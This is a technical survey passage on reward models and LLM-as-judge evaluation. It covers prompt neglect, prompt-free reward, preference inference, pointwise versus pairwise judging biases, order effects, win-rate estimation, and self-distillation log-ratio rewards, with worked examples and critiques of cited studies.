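### Do reward models read the prompt?

The most basic part of the context is the prompt, and a reward model can learn to pay it little attention. To see how, split the score of response *y* to prompt *x* into three parts:

$$r(x,y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x,y)$$

Here *f* is the prompt's offset, *g* is the credit a response gets regardless of the prompt, and *h* depends on how well the response fits the prompt. A reward model with only *g* would give a response the same score under every prompt. It could still do well in training if, for example, annotators usually prefer the longer response.

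An early test for this was Contrast Instructions, which Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built from pairs of similar instructions with different answers. One instruction asks what RAM stands for in computing, and the other asks the same about ROM. The test makes two comparisons:

- Response consistency is how often an instruction's own answer scores higher than the other instruction's answer.
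- Instruction consistency is how often an answer scores higher with its own instruction than with the other one.

Reward models based on the first 7-billion-parameter Llama scored 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, where guessing gives 50%. Majority votes among three of the paper's authors scored about 82% on both. The same reward models were right on 75.6% of ordinary preference pairs, so the usual test did not reveal the problem.

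The two low figures don't mean the same thing, because instruction consistency compares scores across prompts and therefore includes the offsets. Consider a reward model that reads both questions correctly but adds a point to everything under the ROM question:

| | Answer about RAM | Answer about ROM |
|---|---|---|
| Question about RAM | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Question about ROM | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The right answer scores higher under each question, so response consistency is 100%. But the RAM answer scores higher with the wrong question than with its own, so instruction consistency is 50%. Large arbitrary offsets would produce this result for any reward model, however well it used the prompt. The 53.6% is stronger evidence of neglect because the offset cancels there. A cleaner measure would compare the RAM answer's lead under the two questions. It leads by 0.5 under its own question and trails by 0.5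 under the other, a difference of 1. Both *f* and *g* cancel, leaving only the fit between prompt and response.

Reward models that neglected the prompt also affected the language models trained with them. Shen and colleagues trained one language model with a standard reward model and another with a reward model that had also learned from contrasting instructions. Human raters preferred the second language model's answers in 42% of comparisons and the first's in 31%, and were unsure about the rest. The second model's answers were more useful, but hardly more relevant or factual.

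Later reward models also seem to give the prompt less weight than expected. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question generally changed a worked solution's score less than removing parts of the solution. That is not necessarily a fault, because a worked solution often reveals the question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use a more complete design, rescoring each response under its own prompt, a generic instruction, wrong prompts and three paraphrases of its prompt. A good reward model should lower the score under wrong prompts but not under paraphrases.

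### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, used the gap between two responses' reward scores to measure how much of a preference comes from the responses alone. They took QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that did well on benchmarks, and replaced the prompts in its training data with random ones. The score gaps between preferred and rejected responses stayed centered on their original values, even though neither response now answered the prompt.

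They split each gap into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part, which is the remainder. The prompt-free part is the number *d* that makes the remainder neutral on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - d\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The average is over the prompts that could have produced the two responses. A simple mean of the gaps would let one prompt with an extreme gap dominate. If four prompts are equally likely, and the gap is 10 under one and -1 under the other three, the mean is 1.75. This favors the first response, although the second scores higher under three of the prompts. The equation gives *d* = -0.31, which favors the second.

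During training, Mao and colleagues prioritize pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap and postpone the rest. In one test, they made the longer response the preferred one in 80% of the training pairs. A reward model trained the ordinary way quickly learned to prefer longer responses and averaged 50.6% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 55.8% for one trained with their method. With ordinary preference data, the method raised accuracy from 63% to 72% for a reward model based on Llama 3 and from 55% to 64% for one based on Mistral. RewardBench differs from the training data, so these gains suggest that relying less on prompt-free reward helps a model generalize.

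Some prompt-free reward is justified. A coherent answer is better than a garbled one under almost any prompt, and a reward model should score it higher. Mao and colleagues' method may work because it delays the easy pairs rather than removing this preference. Despite the prompt-swapping result, at least some reward models can use context, though ordinary training data seldom requires it. The Mistral reward model in Pitis and colleagues' study, for example, rose from 51% to 87% when a criterion decided the answer.

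### Inferring a user's preferences from demonstrations

A context can also show a preference without stating it. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile of each user from some of the user's choices, then gave the profile to their context-aware reward model. Averaged over five invented users, the model's agreement with the user's preferences rose from 53% without a profile to 64% with one based on two choices and 76% with one based on 32. With the true profile, agreement was 80%.

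Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, skip the written profile. Their model sees pairs of responses with the user's choices and predicts the next choice directly. In their theory, each pair has a feature difference φ, such as how much more accurate or concise one response is. The user has a list of weights θ, one per feature, and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of φᵀθ. The model, a single layer of linear attention (a simplified transformer), averages the demonstrations and applies one fixed linear conversion, learned in training, to the result. With unlimited demonstrations, the average approaches

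$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\varphi^\top\theta\big)\,\varphi\big]$$

The tanh function levels off, so strong preferences look more alike than they are. For example, with a single feature that is always +1 or -1, a user with a weight of 1 produces an average of 0.46, and a user with a weight of 4 produces 0.96. Multiplying by 2.16 recovers the first user's weight but gives the second a weight of 2.1 instead of 4. Both preferences are in the right direction, but one point of predicted score stands for a different strength of preference depending on the demonstrations.

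With several features, the order of responses can change too. Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1, and both features are again independently +1 or -1. The averages are 0.946 and 0.041, a ratio of 23 to 1 instead of the user's 4 to 1. If the conversion treats the two features alike, the model gives brevity almost no weight. Now suppose the first response in a new pair leads by 0.1 on accuracy and trails by 1 on brevity. The user prefers the second response, because 4 × 0.1 is less than 1 × 1, but the model picks the first, because 0.946 × 0.1 is more than 0.041 × 1.

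The paper proves that in some populations, an error of this kind remains for some users however many demonstrations the model is given. It concludes that choices alone are not enough for any transformer to adapt to new users, but the proof covers only the simplified transformer. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, choices do contain the missing information, because a user who picks the more accurate response 98% of the time has a stronger preference than one who picks it 73% of the time. Ordinary logistic regression on enough choices would recover both weights, so the limit in the proof comes from the fixed linear conversion.

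As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose recording how long each choice takes, since people decide faster when their preference is strong. In a standard model of decision-making, dividing the average choice by the average response time gives twice the score gap, without leveling off as the gap grows. They also trained GPT-2 in a simulation, although their proof does not apply to full transformers like it. Adding response times raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for users unlike those in training, and lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for users like those in training. The benefit for new kinds of users was smaller on real food choices by 42 people, where, given 16 demonstrations, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to collect reliably.

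### Choosing weights between different qualities

Even if a scorer follows every context perfectly, we may not know how its scores from different contexts compare. In *Context Matters*, a study of robots that learn from people, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue that context often changes the importance of a feature but not the underlying preference. For example, a robot can ignore a cold stove but must keep away from a hot one, even though its user values safety over efficiency in both cases. If the same holds for responses, scorers could measure accuracy or warmth the same way in every context, and only the weights would change.

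Suppose one rubric asks for accuracy and another for warmth, and a judge measures both without error on scales from 0 to 10. Response A has 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, and response B has 5 and 7. With a weight of *w* on accuracy and 1 - *w* on warmth, their totals are

$$A = 4 + 4w, \qquad B = 7 - 2w$$

A is better if *w* is above 0.5, and B is better if it is below. The scores are already exact, so more precision would not show which response is better. The choice of weight stops mattering only when one response is at least as good as the other on both qualities.

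Calibration to human ratings has the same limit if the raters judge each quality separately. It can show that an 8 for accuracy matches what people call very accurate and that a 7 for warmth matches what they call warm, but not how much warmth is worth giving up for a point of accuracy. Matching percentiles doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the top tenth of responses for warmth are worth as much as the top tenth for accuracy. Few people would accept that assumption for a set of answers about drug doses, where an inaccurate answer could injure someone and a cold one could not.

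Raters can judge how much warmth should count relative to accuracy by comparing whole responses across the two rubrics, or by rating how much each response is worth overall. A scorer calibrated to those ratings has a common scale, but that scale depends on the raters' weights, and doctors and patients might choose different ones. A developer can also set the weights directly. Dividing the scores under each rubric by their standard deviation sets weights too, even if nobody chose them, because it makes a typical difference in warmth count as much as a typical difference in accuracy.

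## Whether judging responses side by side solves the problem

Pairwise judging puts both responses under the same prompt and rubric, so their shared offset cancels out and the judge doesn't need a stable scale. But each response also becomes part of the context in which the judge reads the other. And a win doesn't measure absolute quality, because a response can win by being the better of two bad ones.

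### What a direct comparison gains

When a judge scores responses in separate calls, its standard can drift between calls even if the prompt and rubric stay the same. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) measured this by judging the same fixed responses repeatedly. The mean variance of the rewards between runs was 0.026 when the judge scored each response alone and 0.016 when it ranked the whole group in one call. Part of that reduction may come from the rule that converts ranks into rewards, because a rule that spaces rewards closely lowers the variance without making the judge more consistent.

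Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asks how reliably a single judge can rank language models. If σ²ₛ is the variance that comes from real differences between models, and σ²ₛⱼ is the variance that comes from judges favoring different models, then the reliability of one judge can't rise above

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

however many questions the benchmark has. With pointwise scores from 0 to 5, this ceiling was between 0.600 and 0.792 on four sets of questions. When the judges instead compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, it was 0.986.

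The real gap between pointwise and pairwise judging is probably smaller. The pointwise figures come from nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With six current judges, the ceilings were 0.798 to 0.929. The pairwise test had only four judges and 11 models, and the lower bound of its 95% interval was 0.934, or 0.824 without the oldest models. The judges must have agreed more about which answer was better than about how many points each deserved, because a judge's general severity affects all models equally and cancels under both protocols, so removing it can't explain the gain.

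Weaker judges may not benefit at all from seeing responses side by side. In their study of judgment distributions, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of RewardBench pairs when it chose between the responses and on 88.0% when it scored each one separately. Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate when it scored them separately, at 79.3% compared with at most 76.8% side by side. They suggest that only a capable judge can use the extra context.

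### How each response affects the other's score

Let *e*₁₂ be the amount that the presence of response 2 adds to the judge's score for response 1, and *e*₂₁ the reverse. If both responses share an offset *a* and a unit of 1, the judge sees a gap of

$$(a + q_1 + e_{12}) - (a + q_2 + e_{21}) = (q_1 - q_2) + (e_{12} - e_{21})$$

The offset cancels, but the effects of the responses on each other cancel only if they are equal.

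*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested for such effects by having two Llama 3 judges rank three responses at a time. Replacing the third response reversed the order of the other two in 10.5% of cases for the smaller judge and 7.1% for the larger. When the replaced response came first in the prompt, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%. Some of these reversals may be noise between runs.

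The main experiment added features that should not affect the verdict. Four open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, first chose between two answers to an MT-bench question. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, under instructions not to change any facts or correct any mistakes. In pairwise judging, the rewritten answer won about 35% of the time. When the judges scored each answer alone from 1 to 7, it won about 9% of the time. The three styles had about the same effect.

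A rewrite might improve an answer, so the team also used 400 prompts with formatting instructions that a program can check. When both answers followed every instruction, the correct verdict was a tie. The pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of these cases, while the pointwise judges gave equal scores in 85% to 93%. In another test, where one answer broke at least one instruction, both kinds of judges usually identified that answer as worse. When that answer had an assertive tone, pairwise accuracy fell sharply but pointwise accuracy stayed about the same.

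Pointwise judges, which grade each answer separately, may share the bias but show it less. Suppose a judge values an assertive tone at 0.2 points. If it compares two equally good answers side by side, it always picks the more assertive one. If it grades them separately in whole numbers, the tone changes a grade only when the answer was within 0.2 points of the next grade, so about 80% of such pairs still tie. Tripathi and colleagues weighted each grade by its probability, which should avoid rounding, but so many ties suggest that the judges put nearly all the probability on one grade.

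Coarse grades hide real preferences in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o's most likely grades for two RewardBench responses were equal, its probability-weighted average grades still favored the right response 72% of the time.

Developers could exploit the bias to move up a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models climbed considerably in a pairwise ranking but less in a pointwise one.

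### Ordinary answers and deceptive ones

Which protocol is more accurate depends on the answers. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, compared the two on MT-bench and on 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks polished but does not follow the instruction. The table gives agreement with human judgments, in percent, and includes PRePair, the remedy they propose:

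| Judge | MT-bench, pointwise | MT-bench, pairwise | MT-bench, PRePair | LLMBar, pointwise | LLMBar, pairwise | LLMBar, PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 |

Four judges did better pairwise than pointwise on ordinary answers but worse on deceptive ones. A fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, did better pointwise on both. The difference on LLMBar was only 1.9 points for GPT-4o, so it may be even smaller for newer judges.

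The MT-bench results probably exaggerate the advantage of pairwise judging, because the pointwise judges gave plain grades, which often tie, instead of the probability-weighted averages they gave on LLMBar. When Wang and colleagues used such averages on MT-bench pairs with unanimous human verdicts, GPT-4o's best pairwise result was less than four points above its best pointwise result.

Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaws in the worse answer and then chosen it anyway. PRePair therefore has the judge write an assessment of each answer without seeing the other, then choose between them with both assessments in its prompt. Across six judges, this raised accuracy on the deceptive pairs by 11 points on average. Asking for the same assessments with both answers in view raised it by only 3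 points, so most of the gain came from keeping the answers apart. On MT-bench, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini each scored about three points lower with the method.

### Order effects and repeated runs

Judges also tend to favor one position. If the first answer gets a bonus of *p* and A's true lead over B is Δ, the measured lead is Δ + *p* when A goes first and Δ - *p* when A goes second. Averaging the two orders gives Δ, which removes the bias if both answers gain the same amount from going first. If the judge reports only a winner and *p* is larger than Δ, the two orders give opposite verdicts and the result is a tie.

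In Anand's test, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often on average when its answer came first. The effect varied a lot between models and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting the average would not correct it.

Order effects are a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where the same pair can lead to opposite choices being rewarded depending on which response comes first. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which builds a reward model for generated images, found many reversals when the order changed, mainly in smaller judges. It trains the reward model on pairwise preferences but uses pointwise scores as rewards, partly because of these reversals and partly because comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses would take 120 comparisons, or 240 in both orders.

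A judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini choose between the same two answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times, in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the task. The median rates were only 4% and 6% for the two judges, but more than a quarter of tasks had rates above 20%. In a smaller test at temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

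Showing the answers in random order makes the main figure hard to interpret, because a judge that always chose the first answer would reverse its verdict about half the time, even if it were otherwise deterministic. The answers were also closely matched, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so typical pairs should produce fewer reversals. A majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, but voting doesn't remove a bias that all the runs share.

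The same judges also scored each answer alone 50 times, and these scores were noisy too. Differences between repeated scores of the same answer accounted for 44.7% of the variance, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The two answers to a task differed by only 0.19 points on average for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that judges pick winners even when their own scores provide little evidence of a difference.

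That conclusion is too strong. It rests on a significance test of whether one set of answers scored higher across all tasks, which can find no significant difference even if most tasks have a clear winner. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points per score, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1 points after 50 runs. The observed gaps were two to four times as large, so the pointwise scores probably reflected small but real preferences.

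### Scoring a whole group in one pass

A reward model can also read all the responses in a group together. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, join the responses to a prompt into one sequence and train a model to give each response its own score in a single pass. The loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

where *r*_best is the score of the response that annotators ranked first. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry loss, and with more it still leaves each group's offset undetermined.

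Joint scoring averaged 64.8% accuracy on six benchmarks of answers about images and videos, compared with 54.0% when the same base model scored responses one at a time. With a second base model, joint scoring averaged only slightly higher, at 65.1% compared with 63.0%, and separate scoring was more accurate on three of the six benchmarks.

Joint scoring still gives each response a different context. The model reads from left to right, so the first response has only the prompt before it, while the fourth also has three other responses that can affect its score. Subtracting the group's average does not remove these differences. Yang and colleagues shuffle the responses during training, which discourages the model from giving any position a fixed bonus, but a response's score can still depend on what comes before it.

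The joint scores worked well as GRPO rewards. On WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, they raised the trained model's win rate from 54.6% to 60.2%, while a reward model that scored responses separately raised it to 55.8%. The scoring method may not explain the whole difference, because the run with joint scores updated all of the language model's weights and the run with separate scores updated only a small added set. Updating all the weights with separate scoring had made the model worse.

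The same paper also tested whether prompted judges pick the best of four responses as accurately when they see all four together as when they make six pairwise comparisons. On image questions, GPT-5 did about equally well both ways (87.5% and 87.1%). InternVL3-78B fell from 65.0% with pairs to 52.1% with all four together, while Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 60.8% to 67.5%. So the effect of adding candidates to the context depends heavily on the judge.

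### Comparative judgment by experts

The strongest result for side-by-side comparison comes from law. In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026), 51 legal professionals assessed answers to 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers at three levels of quality, following instructions to vary features such as depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers under an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. Rankings from the comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for rankings from the rubric scores. Random orders would average zero. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7. When GPT-5.4 did the same work, the correlations were 0.421 for comparisons and -0.250 for rubric scores.

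An offset can't explain why the rubrics did so badly, because each lawyer who used a rubric scored all three answers to a task with it. The lawyers who compared answers used no rubric, so the study changed two things at once, and much of the gain may come from dropping the rubric. The paper suggests that rubrics miss qualities that experts recognize but find hard to list. It also acknowledges that the instructions may have left stylistic traces that lawyers notice when judging by overall impression. Because the instructions raised or lowered every quality together, the test included no answers that were, say, thorough but unclear. A rubric might do better on such answers.

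When LLMs reviewed academic papers, comparing papers had an advantage over scoring them separately, but it disappeared when each method was evaluated at its own base rate. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) therefore attributes the advantage to where the scores fall on the scale rather than to a better ordering of the papers. If so, calibrating the absolute scores might achieve much the same result.

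### Turning verdicts into win rates

Pairwise verdicts can be combined across prompts because a win counts the same on each of them, whatever the offset and unit. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, proposes estimating how often system A would beat system B on a random prompt:

$$\theta = P(Q_A > Q_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(Q_A = Q_B)$$

Here *Q* is quality according to a trusted standard, such as human ratings. A cheap judge assesses every prompt, and people label only a small sample. The method has three steps:

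1. For each prompt, record the judge's margin *z*, which is either its stated preference for A or the difference between its separate scores for the two responses.
2. On the labelled sample, estimate *m(z)*, the chance that A wins given the margin.
3. Average *m(z)* over all the prompts.

Sood fitted the curve *m(z)* = σ(4.26*z*) to a public dataset with scores from 0 to 1. With this curve, margins of 0.3, 0 and -0.1 on three prompts become chances of winning of 78%, 50% and 40%, which average to an estimated win rate of 56%. The estimate can be right even if some prompts have larger units than others, as long as the labelled sample has the same mix of prompts as the full set. If the sample is mostly code and the full set is mostly essays, the curve may not apply.

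The paper's data provide little evidence for pairwise judging. The judge, GPT-4.1 nano, never saw two responses together in these tests, and GPT-5 took the place of human raters. When the judge gave two responses different scores, it ordered them as GPT-5 did 73.6% of the time, but most of these pairs combined responses to different prompts. Only 49 pairs shared a prompt. The judge gave tied scores on 23 of these and picked the right winner in 22 of the other 26. In 18 of those 26, one response came from a deliberately unhelpful system. The judge got all 18 right, but only four of the remaining eight.

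Win rates also need large samples. Anand estimates that a benchmark with 500 questions and one judge can reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more. Of 53 published improvements in win rate, 37 were too small to detect reliably at their benchmark's usual size, although the threshold may differ for other judges and models.

Counting wins discards their size. Suppose that two systems have these qualities on a scale from 0 to 10:

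| Share of prompts | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| 40% | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Average | 5.5 | 7.0 |

A wins on 60% of prompts, but its average quality is 1.5 points lower than B's. A hospital choosing between the two would want B, because 40% of A's answers are poor. Sood accepts that win rates are not enough for setting safety thresholds or weighing benefits against drawbacks, and argues for them only where a judge is much better at ranking responses than at measuring their quality.

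The win rate in this example also depends on who decides each comparison. If a large panel votes on every prompt, A wins 60% of them. If a single rater decides, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 55% of the time on the close prompts and 2% on the others, or 34% overall. Two careful evaluations could therefore disagree about which system wins more often. Individual raters make more mistakes when the responses are close in quality, so their win rates partly reflect the size of the gap.

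Even if every verdict is correct, the verdicts may not produce a ranking. Suppose three kinds of prompt are equally common, and three systems rank A > B > C on the first kind, B > C > A on the second, and C > A > B on the third. Then A beats B on two thirds of prompts, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds. Giving each system a single score cannot reproduce these results, and a Bradley-Terry fit would rate all three equal.

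### When the two responses have different rubrics

Pairwise judging requires one rubric for both responses. If each response has its own rubric, someone has to choose which rubric the judge uses, and that choice can decide the winner. In the earlier example of accuracy and warmth, running the comparison under each rubric gives each response one win, and breaking the tie requires deciding how much each quality matters.

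Without a rubric, as when the lawyers compared answers, the judge decides how much each criterion counts. Those weights are unknown and may change from one pair to the next.

If a developer asks a judge which of two responses does better by its own rubric, the judge has to estimate how much harder one rubric is than the other. A shared rubric would avoid this, because its difficulty would affect both responses equally.

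## Rewards from a model shown a different demonstration for each response

In self-distillation, a language model writes a response, then calculates how likely that response would have been with a demonstration in the prompt. The reward is how much the demonstration changes the response's log-probability, so the same text can get a different reward with each demonstration.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this to teach a model new skills from expert examples. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, with a demonstration *c*, their log-ratio reward is

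$$r(y,x,c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

If the demonstration makes a response twice as likely, the reward is 0.69, and if it makes the response half as likely, the reward is -0.69. The model is called the teacher when it sees the demonstration and the student when it doesn't, but both are the same network or recent copies of it.

### Where the formula comes from

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, with the current model as the reference model. Solving it for the reward gives

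$$r(y,x) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where π* is the best next policy, π is the current model, and *Z* is the sum in that formula's denominator. Nobody knows π*, so Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the demonstration reveals it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \approx \pi(y \mid x, c)$$

Substituting this and dropping β and the last term leaves the log-ratio reward. They justify dropping them by noting that linear transformations of a reward do not change the optimal policy.

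That is true for a single demonstration, but each demonstration implies its own reward function and therefore its own *Z*. Dropping the last term sets *Z* to 1 for every demonstration, however high or low the true rewards are. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first and β is 1. True rewards of 5 and 4.6 become 0.18 and -0.22, and so do true rewards of 1 and 0.6. DPO also fixes a zero point for rewards on each prompt, but here each demonstration has its own zero point.

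### Does a demonstration reveal the best policy?

If Shenfeld and colleagues' assumption holds, the teacher should perform about as well as the best policy and stay about as close to the current model. They test both predictions. On ToolAlpaca, where a model must choose the right software tool for a request, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of examples alone and 100% with a demonstration. The team read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found them all valid. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations with ordinary fine-tuning.

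These results show that the teacher writes good responses and stays close to the original model, but not that the log-ratio ranks responses by quality. A teacher that always solves the task but usually uses one phrasing would pass both tests and still give lower rewards to correct responses phrased differently.

There are signs that this happens. Some of the trained models picked up the teacher's habit of opening with phrases like "Based on the text...", even when they had no text. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a reference solution to each math problem. The teacher and student differed much more on a few stylistic tokens (words or parts of words) than on the mathematical ones, so the team capped how much any one token could contribute.

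The training signal is still useful. When Shenfeld and colleagues used it to teach a model about natural disasters that happened after its training cutoff, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### What the reward measures

The log-ratio reward has another interpretation. If the model's probabilities with and without a demonstration come from one joint distribution *P* over responses and demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives

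$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x,c)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(y,c \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)\,P(c \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(c \mid x,y)}{P(c \mid x)}$$

The middle expression is the pointwise mutual information between the response and the demonstration. The last expression shows that a response gets a high reward if it makes the demonstration easier to guess.

Language models need not have such a joint distribution. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, checked one consequence on multiple-choice questions. A model's answer probabilities when the prompt doesn't give an answer should be a weighted average of its probabilities when the prompt gives the answer as A, B, C or D. This held almost exactly on all 100 questions for Qwen3-8B and on 80 of 100 for OLMo-3-7B. But a model that always repeats the letter in its prompt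 passes this test whatever its probabilities are without the letter, and Qwen3-8B nearly always repeated the letter.

If the identity holds, no reward can exceed -log *P(c|x)*, so the maximum depends on how predictable the demonstration is. If the context is only the answer and there are 1,000 equally likely answers, the maximum is 6.9. A long worked solution is far less predictable, so it allows much larger rewards. Li, Hong and Lan (2026), in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, measured how much the context changed the log-probability of each token in a response. The average change was 0.90 nats on one math benchmark with full solutions as context, and 0.039 nats on problems from the AIME mathematics competition with only the answers as context. The problems differed too, so the context may not account for the whole gap.

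Two further facts do not depend on the joint distribution. Averaged over responses that the model writes without a demonstration,

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x,c)\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[e^{r}] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x,c) = 1$$

The mean reward is zero or negative, and it falls as the demonstration moves the model further, which creates an offset that varies with *c*. However, the mean of *e* to the power of the reward is 1 for every demonstration, so at most 5% of the model's own responses can score more than 3. A score of 3 therefore has a common meaning across contexts, but it describes the model's own distribution, not quality.

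Suppose a model gives responses A and B with equal probability. One demonstration raises A to 60% and another raises it to 90%:

| | First demonstration | Second demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 60% | 90% |
| Reward for A | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Reward for B | -0.22 | -1.61 |
| Mean reward | -0.02 | -0.51 |
| Mean of *e* to the power of the reward | 1 | 1 |

If the model writes A twice and each copy is scored with a different demonstration, subtracting the group's average reward leaves -0.20 for one copy and +0.20 for the other.

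Subtracting the mean score for each demonstration makes the mismatch worse, because A then scores 0.20 with the first demonstration and 1.10 with the second. The scores differ in scale as well as offset, since the gap between A and B is 0.41 with the first and 2.20 with the second.

The reward scale also changes as the model learns. If the teacher stays the same, A's reward under the first demonstration is zero once the student gives A 60% of the time without help, even though A's quality has not changed.

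Shenfeld and colleagues avoid these problems because they sample one response per prompt and never rank responses. Their update also sums over every possible next token, weighted by the student's probabilities, so any amount a demonstration adds equally to all tokens at a position cancels exactly. Differences in unit do not cancel, and a demonstration that changes the teacher's predictions more produces a larger update.

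### Separating generic from input-specific credit

A token can earn a reward without having much to do with the question. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a programming answer got credit for `import` and for filler phrases as well as for its choice of algorithm. Their method, CREDIT, tests each token by swapping the question for another from the same training batch, *x′*, and keeping the response and the context *c* (here a correct answer or test results). If the teacher still finds the token likely, the credit is generic. The corrected reward for token *t* is

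$$R_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x,c,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})} - \lambda \log \pi(y_t \mid x',c,y_{<t})$$

where *y* with the subscript < *t* stands for the tokens before it. The experiments set λ to 0.1. If `import` has a 90% chance under the wrong question, the correction adds 0.01 to its reward. If the word "swap" has a 0.3% chance there, it gains 0.58.

Shen and colleagues compared CREDIT with GRPO and with SDPO, which uses the uncorrected log-ratio. The table gives average accuracy over four science subjects and a tool-use task, in percent:

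| Model | GRPO | SDPO | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 54.6 | 63.8 | 68.2 |

Most of the gain over SDPO on OLMo came from biology (42.0% to 54.1%) and tool use (61.5% to 67.4%), where the margins of error were 10 points or more. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the correction raised accuracy from 48.1% to 49.8%. Values of λ above 0.1 made the results worse. These results are modest evidence that input-specific credit helps.

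CREDIT compares contexts by subtracting a token's log-probability under one question from its log-probability under another. It uses the result only to assign credit to tokens. The paper's theory section adds up the rewards over a whole response, but the paper never uses those totals to rank responses.

The totals would make a poor ranking because they still contain the offset from *c* and the correction adds more to longer responses. If tokens have an average log-probability of -0.5 under the wrong question, a 500-token response gains 25 points and a 250-token response gains 12.5.

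### Choosing a context for each response

SDPO comes from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, and it already gives each response its own context. A program that crashed gets its own error message, for instance, or a successful attempt at the same problem. The advantage of token *t* in response *i* is

$$ A_{i,t}^{\text{SDPO}} = \log\frac{\pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

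where *f* is the feedback for that response. Unlike GRPO's advantage, this one contains no other response's score, so the contexts can differ without making any comparison unfair. On LiveCodeBench, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%.

Li and colleagues choose the context more deliberately in Hindsight Self-Distillation (HSD), which samples eight responses to a problem and checks which are correct. For each response, HSD shows the teacher the correct answer and a different response that succeeded, picked at random. If no other response succeeded, it shows only the answer. This is meant to locate where a failed attempt went wrong. The failed and successful attempts may begin identically, and the teacher should differ most from the student where the two attempts diverge.

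In 512 failed attempts, about 55% of the credit fell within eight tokens of that point, compared with less than a fifth when the teacher saw only the answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose too, in percent:

| Model | GRPO | Teacher sees the answer only | HSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.5 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.7 | 41.5 | 46.0 |

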